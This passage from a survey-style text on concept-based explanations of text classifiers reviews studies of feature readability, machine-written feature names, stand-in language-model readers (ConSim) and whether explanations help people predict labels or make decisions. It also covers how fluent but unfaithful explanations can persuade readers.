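With a million units, people can check only a small sample by hand. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for automatic measures of how easily people can understand a unit. The simplest measure that worked is the similarity of embeddings among the tokens that activate a unit most and the context words that matter most to those tokens. A unit that responds to "north", "west" and "eastern" scores high, while one that responds to "carbohydrates", "musician" and "caution" scores low.

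The researchers compared this word-similarity measure with ratings from three people and with the common method of having a language model predict a unit's activity from its description. The two automatic methods matched the human ratings about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.70 for word similarity and 0.67 for the language model. But the language model's scores varied too much between runs, with a correlation below the usual standard of 0.9. The language model method also cost about $1 per unit, while the similarity measure is cheap and always gives the same result.

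Word similarity, like the coherence scores for ClassifSAE's units, works better for topics than for sarcasm. A unit that responds to "great", "brilliant" and "charming" would score well, but the score can't show whether it detects sincere or false praise. Li and colleagues also found little correlation (0 to 0.3) between a unit's readability and its effect on the model's output. Choosing the most readable units for an explanation could therefore leave out those that affect the output most.

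### Human names against machine names

In their 2026 work on interpretable language models, Madsen and colleagues tested whether machine-written names are worse than human ones. The names came from a library of more than 33,000 features built by the company Guide Labs. A language model had tagged millions of passages, a program had grouped similar tags, and another language model had named each group. These features are groups of tags rather than SAE units, but in both cases a language model can write a fluent name for a feature that means nothing to people.

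To judge each feature, people saw a list of words that were unusually common in its passages. The researchers ranked the words by lift, a word's frequency in those passages divided by its frequency overall. Nine people first wrote their own names for 100 features and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

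Eight people then rated names for 34 of the features without knowing who had written each name. The names included the machine's, those written by other participants, and those of other features. The machine's names scored about as well as or better than the human names, and both scored much higher than the names of other features.

This is encouraging for ordinary topics, although the company was evaluating its own library. It shows only that the names fit the word lists, because the raters didn't check the names against full passages. A word list doesn't show how a writer uses each word, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether "sarcasm" was the right name for a feature.

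### Translating vectors into text

A trained decoder can also describe a whole representation in words, without naming each dimension. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) does this for representations of writing style. Kim and Jurgens had three language models answer questions while following one to ten of 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use humor to engage", which produced 1.8 million texts with known instructions. They then trained a small network to convert a text's style representation into input for another language model, which writes out the instructions.

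The decoder recovered the original instructions better than a language model that read the text itself and described its style. The model's descriptions matched the originals even less well than instructions drawn at random from the dataset. Format may partly explain this, since the random instructions came from the same list as the correct ones.

A second test depends less on wording. Kim and Jurgens gave the decoded instructions to a language model, had it write about something else, and compared the style representations of the new and original texts. The representations were closer than with any competing method, including for texts written by people. This is good evidence that the instructions capture much of what the representation contains. It doesn't confirm every phrase, because one wrong instruction among several correct ones might barely change the result. The decoder explains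 a model trained to recognise authors, so a clickbait classifier would need its own decoder and tests.

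## Do explanations in linguistic terms help people?

Suppose a platform removes the headline "Doctors are stunned by this one kitchen habit" and gives its author the explanation "withholds the key fact; exaggerates". She may prefer this to a copy of the headline with a few words highlighted. The explanation may also help her predict which of her other headlines the classifier would flag, and help an editor who reviews the removal judge it more accurately. Each of these benefits can occur without the others. If the classifier actually relies on the phrase "this one", the author could be satisfied with the explanation and still change the wrong part of her next headline.

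### Preference for explanations in words

The clearest evidence about preference comes from a study of fake product reviews. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first asked ten people how they recognise such reviews. The interviewees distrusted contradictions, very long descriptions and repeated urging to buy, and they trusted reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. The researchers put these cues into a prompt that had ChatGPT classify each review and use the cues to explain its verdict. A second prompt turned the result into a short explanation for shoppers. One explanation cited the reviewer's description of the product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. These explanations were compared with the review text itself, in which words were coloured by their influence on a separately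 trained classifier.

The main study had 166 participants, all of whom had shopped online. Each saw six reviews with both explanations and compared the explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (explanation in words much better).

| What participants compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust in the system's decision | 1.22 |
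| Help with deciding | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants clearly preferred the explanations in words and found them more persuasive. But the six ratings are too closely correlated to count as separate findings. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and help with deciding had one of 0.96, so participants probably rated one overall impression several times. The study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, so the rating for help with deciding reflects that impression too.

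The explanations also differed in more than format. The highlighting came from one classifier and the explanations in words from another, ChatGPT, which had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw it explain a wrong classification. Nobody tested whether ChatGPT's stated reasons had influenced its classifications, and the prompt steered it towards reasons that people already find sensible. The second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so the persuasiveness rating partly reflects how well ChatGPT followed that instruction.

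Naveed and colleagues still expect highlighting to work well for tasks such as sentiment classification, where single words often determine the label, unlike fake-review detection, where real and fake reviews share much of their vocabulary. A few participants valued highlighting for its speed, and several suggested combining a short explanation with selected highlights.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

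Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict a model's outputs. Researchers usually measure it as the share of texts for which the person's guess matches the model's label, even when that label is wrong.

A high score on a prediction test can be misleading, because people often know the right answer anyway. If a clickbait classifier is right about 90% of headlines, someone who recognises clickbait perfectly will predict 90% of its labels without any explanation. Researchers therefore need to compare scores with and without explanations, and to include enough texts that the classifier gets wrong. For example, they could test a classifier that relies on the phrase "this one" with the headline "Flood spares this one bridge, the Old Mill crossing". A reader who knows about the phrase would correctly predict "clickbait". A reader told that the classifier looks for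 withheld facts would predict "not clickbait", because the headline names the bridge. So a prediction test can expose an unfaithful explanation even when people like it.

Simhi and Markovitch (2022) ran a small test of this kind on text in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*. They compared each text's representation with those of Wikipedia category names and kept the three most similar categories. Three graduate students saw only these categories and chose between two labels by majority vote. For news stories, their choice matched the classifier's label on 17 of 20 texts. The classifier had been wrong about ten of the 20, so the students must have reproduced at least seven of its mistakes. On a collection of Yahoo texts they matched 13 of 20, so they must have reproduced at least three. The categories evidently conveyed something about how the model represented the texts.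 However, they described topics, and the same method couldn't explain a sentiment classifier because the list of categories lacks the necessary features.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Comparing many explanation methods with human participants is expensive. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as stand-ins, in three steps:

1. The stand-in reads a description of the task, with or without an explanation of the classifier's general behaviour.
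2. It usually also sees example texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with an explanation of each decision.
3. It predicts the classifier's labels for new texts. It gets no explanations of these decisions, since they could give the labels away.

The classifiers identified professions from biographies, sentiment in film reviews and emotions in tweets. The researchers discovered features in the classifiers' representations with five methods. They described each feature to the stand-in by the words that activated it most, or by a label that another language model had proposed. The word lists generally worked better. With GPT-4o-mini as the stand-in, the experiments covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7. This was the overall ranking:

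| Rank | Source of the features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which rebuilds representations by adding parts and never subtracting them |
| 2 (tie) | Sparse autoencoder |
| 2 (tie) | Independent component analysis |
| 4 | The classifier's own units, without any conversion |
| 5 | No explanation |
| 6 | Principal component analysis |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis |

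The two lowest-ranked methods did worse than giving no explanation, so a poor set of features can mislead people. NMF works only on representations without negative numbers, so the researchers had to retrain classifiers to use it. They recommend sparse autoencoders where retraining isn't possible, and independent component analysis as the simplest option.

Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings, with NMF first each time, so the result doesn't depend on one language model. But all the stand-ins could differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues cite earlier evidence that results from stand-ins tend to correlate with human results, but acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank these methods as the stand-ins did.

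Another weakness of the stand-ins is that they may not use the explanations. When the prompts used the real label names, explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions, apparently because it classified the texts without using them. The explanations helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0".

A follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), examined both versions of the test. It broadly reproduced the original ranking, then added highlighted words and free-text reasons as explanations. The test texts were evenly split between the classifier's correct and incorrect decisions, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet stand-ins given only the task description and the label names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Reaching 0.7 requires matching at least 40%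 of the classifier's mistakes, so a stand-in can share a classifier's errors without any information about how the classifier works.

Explanations did little to raise the stand-in's score. In one test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder produced a helpful feature for "dentist", described by words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Singular value decomposition produced "scholarship, Ph.D., professor" as evidence against the label, but both sets of explanations led to the same average score, 0.712. Explicitly telling the stand-in to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most clearly with emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the stand-in couldn't rely on knowing the answer.

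Hiding the label names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately useless explanation that only names the predicted label. Once "surgeon" has been replaced with "Class_0", the explanation "Class_0: surgeon" gives the stand-in the hidden label name but reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation beat every real method. A method can therefore rank highly because its features resemble the labels, which might partly explain NMF's first place.

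The follow-up used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations, though they would probably also solve the task better without them. For now, models standing in for people are useful for discarding methods that perform worse than no explanation, but they can't replace a test on people.

### Features trained to be understandable

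ECO-Concept, from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, uses language models earlier, while the classifier is still learning. It is a bottleneck model that discovers its own features:

1. The model learns 20 vectors, one per feature. The features compete for each word in a text, so that each word belongs mainly to a few of them.
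2. For each feature, the model adds up its share of all the words. A weighted sum of these 20 totals determines the label.
3. GPT-4o reads the texts in which a feature is strongest, with the relevant words marked, and summarises what they have in common in at most ten words.
4. GPT-4o-mini receives only the summary and marks the matching words in other texts. Training then penalises the classifier for differences between these marks and its own, with larger penalties for features that matter more to the label.

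If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, training weakens the feature. The last two steps repeat until the summaries stop changing. ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded an unconstrained RoBERTa classifier on seven datasets. Even after this training, a language model found no clear meaning in 15% to 40% of ECO-Concept's features, depending on the dataset.

Sun and colleagues then tested the features on people. In the intruder test, 42 participants saw four texts with highlighted passages, three for the same feature and one for another, and had to find the odd one out, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. The same participants rated the features for consistency, clarity, relevance and ease of understanding, and gave ECO-Concept the highest ratings on every dataset. In the prediction test, 24 other participants first labelled beer reviews and news stories themselves, then saw an explanation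 and predicted the model's label. The table shows the share of correct answers in each test, with the intruder test results averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | Intruder test | Prediction, beer reviews | Prediction, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 58.8% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx, which uses learned prototypes | 57.1% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel, which uses NMF | 72.9% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
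| ECO-Concept | 80.7% | 98.3% | 86.7% |

The intruder results are good evidence that people can recognise what ECO-Concept's features have in common. The prediction results are harder to interpret. Each method was tested on 20 texts per dataset with three answers per text, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel amounts to one answer out of 60 for beer reviews and two for news. The figures without explanations measure how well people labelled the texts, not how well they predicted the model's output.

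Participants also saw the explanations alongside the texts whose labels they had to predict. The explanations showed how strongly each feature favoured one label over another, so participants could read part of the answer from them. ConSim withholds explanations at this stage to prevent this. The test shows that people can infer the model's label from an explanation, but they might not be able to predict its next decision without one.

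Better predictions didn't always make people more confident. For beer reviews, accuracy rose by more than 17 points with ECO-Concept, but average confidence was 4.45, compared with 4.52 without an explanation. Studies therefore seem to need to measure confidence and understanding separately.

### Deciding with the classifier's help

Shoppers and email users usually care more about making the right decision than about predicting a classifier's output. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models help people decide correctly, using two studies with 705 people in total. In one, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they identified two species of sparrow from photographs. The email classifier used six features, including "time pressure", "problem alert" and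 "reply request". A simple logistic regression, trained separately from the part that detected the features, made the final decision from them, so the explanation showed the actual inputs to that decision.

Participants worked in one of four conditions. Some had no support, some saw only the model's label, and some saw the label with the detected features. The rest could also switch features on or off and see whether the label changed. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

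| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable features | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, but the features gave no significant overall advantage over the label alone. Someone who copied the model's label every time would have scored 80%, and even the best-supported groups scored only three points higher.

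The features helped participants more than average when the model misclassified an email. On these emails, participants who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but explanations should help people notice a model's mistakes. If "time pressure" is listed as a feature of an email that sets no deadline, a reader has a reason to doubt the label. The model misclassified only a fifth of the emails, so the 13-point gain on these adds less than three points to participants' overall accuracy.

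Letting participants edit the features didn't help them further with emails. They changed wrongly detected features more often than correct ones (22% versus 9%), but were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes. More than a third never changed anything. With sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they edited a feature and 79% when they didn't. Those who edited at least once reached 86% overall, significantly more than the 79% with the label alone. Motivation may explain some of this advantage, since more motivated participants would be more likely to try editing.

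Bogani and colleagues suggest that features help most when people find the task difficult and the features are easy to verify. A striped chest is visible in a photograph, whereas "operational tone" in an email is open to interpretation. Sarcasm and exaggeration are closer to the email features. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including that one used images and the other text, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

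### How much readers can use and notice

The email study used only six features to limit the effort of reading them. Many text systems have far more. The hate-speech bottleneck model SCBM scores a text on over 100 adjectives, and the style model LISA scores it on 768 statements about the author.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether longer lists of features make it harder for people to recognise which ones appear in a photograph. The 125 participants found 71.7% of the features present when the list had eight, but 56.8% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Even short lists gave people limited help in predicting the model's output. Participants were right 64.8% of the time with eight features and 60.0% with example images, and results varied widely between participants in both groups.

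The limit on the number of features could be higher for text than for images, because readers don't have to look for features that a program has already computed, such as pronoun counts. It could also be lower, because checking a long article for irony takes more work than checking a photograph for a chair. Showing only the strongest features shortens the list, but it leaves out much of the reason for the label if many small contributions decide it.

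Readers also have to notice when an explanation reveals a fault in the model. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, had people evaluate a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous and explained its judgements with pieces of similar images. Participants readily gave the AI lower ratings when the pieces showed people in a different position relative to the tracks, which matters greatly for safety. They were less perceptive about the less important matter of what the people were doing. Images with varied actions can be a good sign, because they suggest that the AI has learned to ignore such details, but participants rated them about as low as images that consistently showed the wrong action.

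A February 2026 experiment using images of railway trespassers looked at the image background, a feature that should not matter. An AI that ignores the background will show many different ones in the example images in its explanation, so when all the examples have the same background, the AI is probably relying on it. Participants generally didn't mind this warning sign, and sometimes preferred the AI whose examples all shared a background.

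These three studies used images, and nobody has shown the same effects for text, but the last result suggests a risk for features discovered in text classifiers. Suppose an analyst illustrates a unit called "sarcasm" with three sarcastic comments, all about politics. The shared topic should make readers suspect that the unit depends on politics, but they may instead take it as a sign that the examples fit together well. The intruder test wouldn't reveal the error either, since readers could easily pick out a comment about sport.

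### When a convincing explanation is wrong

A fluent explanation can raise people's trust in a verdict whether or not the explanation describes how the classifier reached it. All of ChatGPT's verdicts in the fake-review study were correct, so the study can't show how many people would accept a wrong verdict because its explanation was fluent.

Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlighting illustrates. An explanation can also raise accuracy just by persuading people. The table below starts from the results for emails, with the figures for correct verdicts calculated from the reported averages. The last row describes a hypothetical explanation that carries no information but makes people 10 points more likely to accept any verdict, right or wrong.

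| Support | Accuracy when the model is right | When the model is wrong | Overall, model 80% accurate | Overall, model 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 87.5% | 55% | 81% | 71% |
| Label and features | 87% | 68% | 83% | 77% |
| Label and empty persuasion | 97.5% | 45% | 87% | 71% |

When the model is right 80% of the time, the empty explanation leads to the best decisions overall, because it persuades people to agree with a model that is usually right. Its harm is visible only in the column for the model's mistakes. If fraudsters changed their methods and the model's accuracy fell to 50%, the empty explanation would lose its advantage, but the real features would still help people catch errors, assuming people kept reacting to right and wrong verdicts as before.

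Faithful features may lower trust slightly. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, people who edited features agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label. This was one of eight questions about trust, and the overall ratings didn't differ, so the evidence is weak. But it would be reasonable for people to trust the model slightly less after seeing it detect features that weren't there. A platform that chose its explanations by user satisfaction or trust could therefore reject the ones that expose its classifier's mistakes.

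A trial could test whether explanations inform people or only persuade them by giving one group equally fluent explanations written without access to the classifier's reasoning. If that group did just as well on the cases the classifier got wrong, the real explanations would have added nothing beyond their wording.
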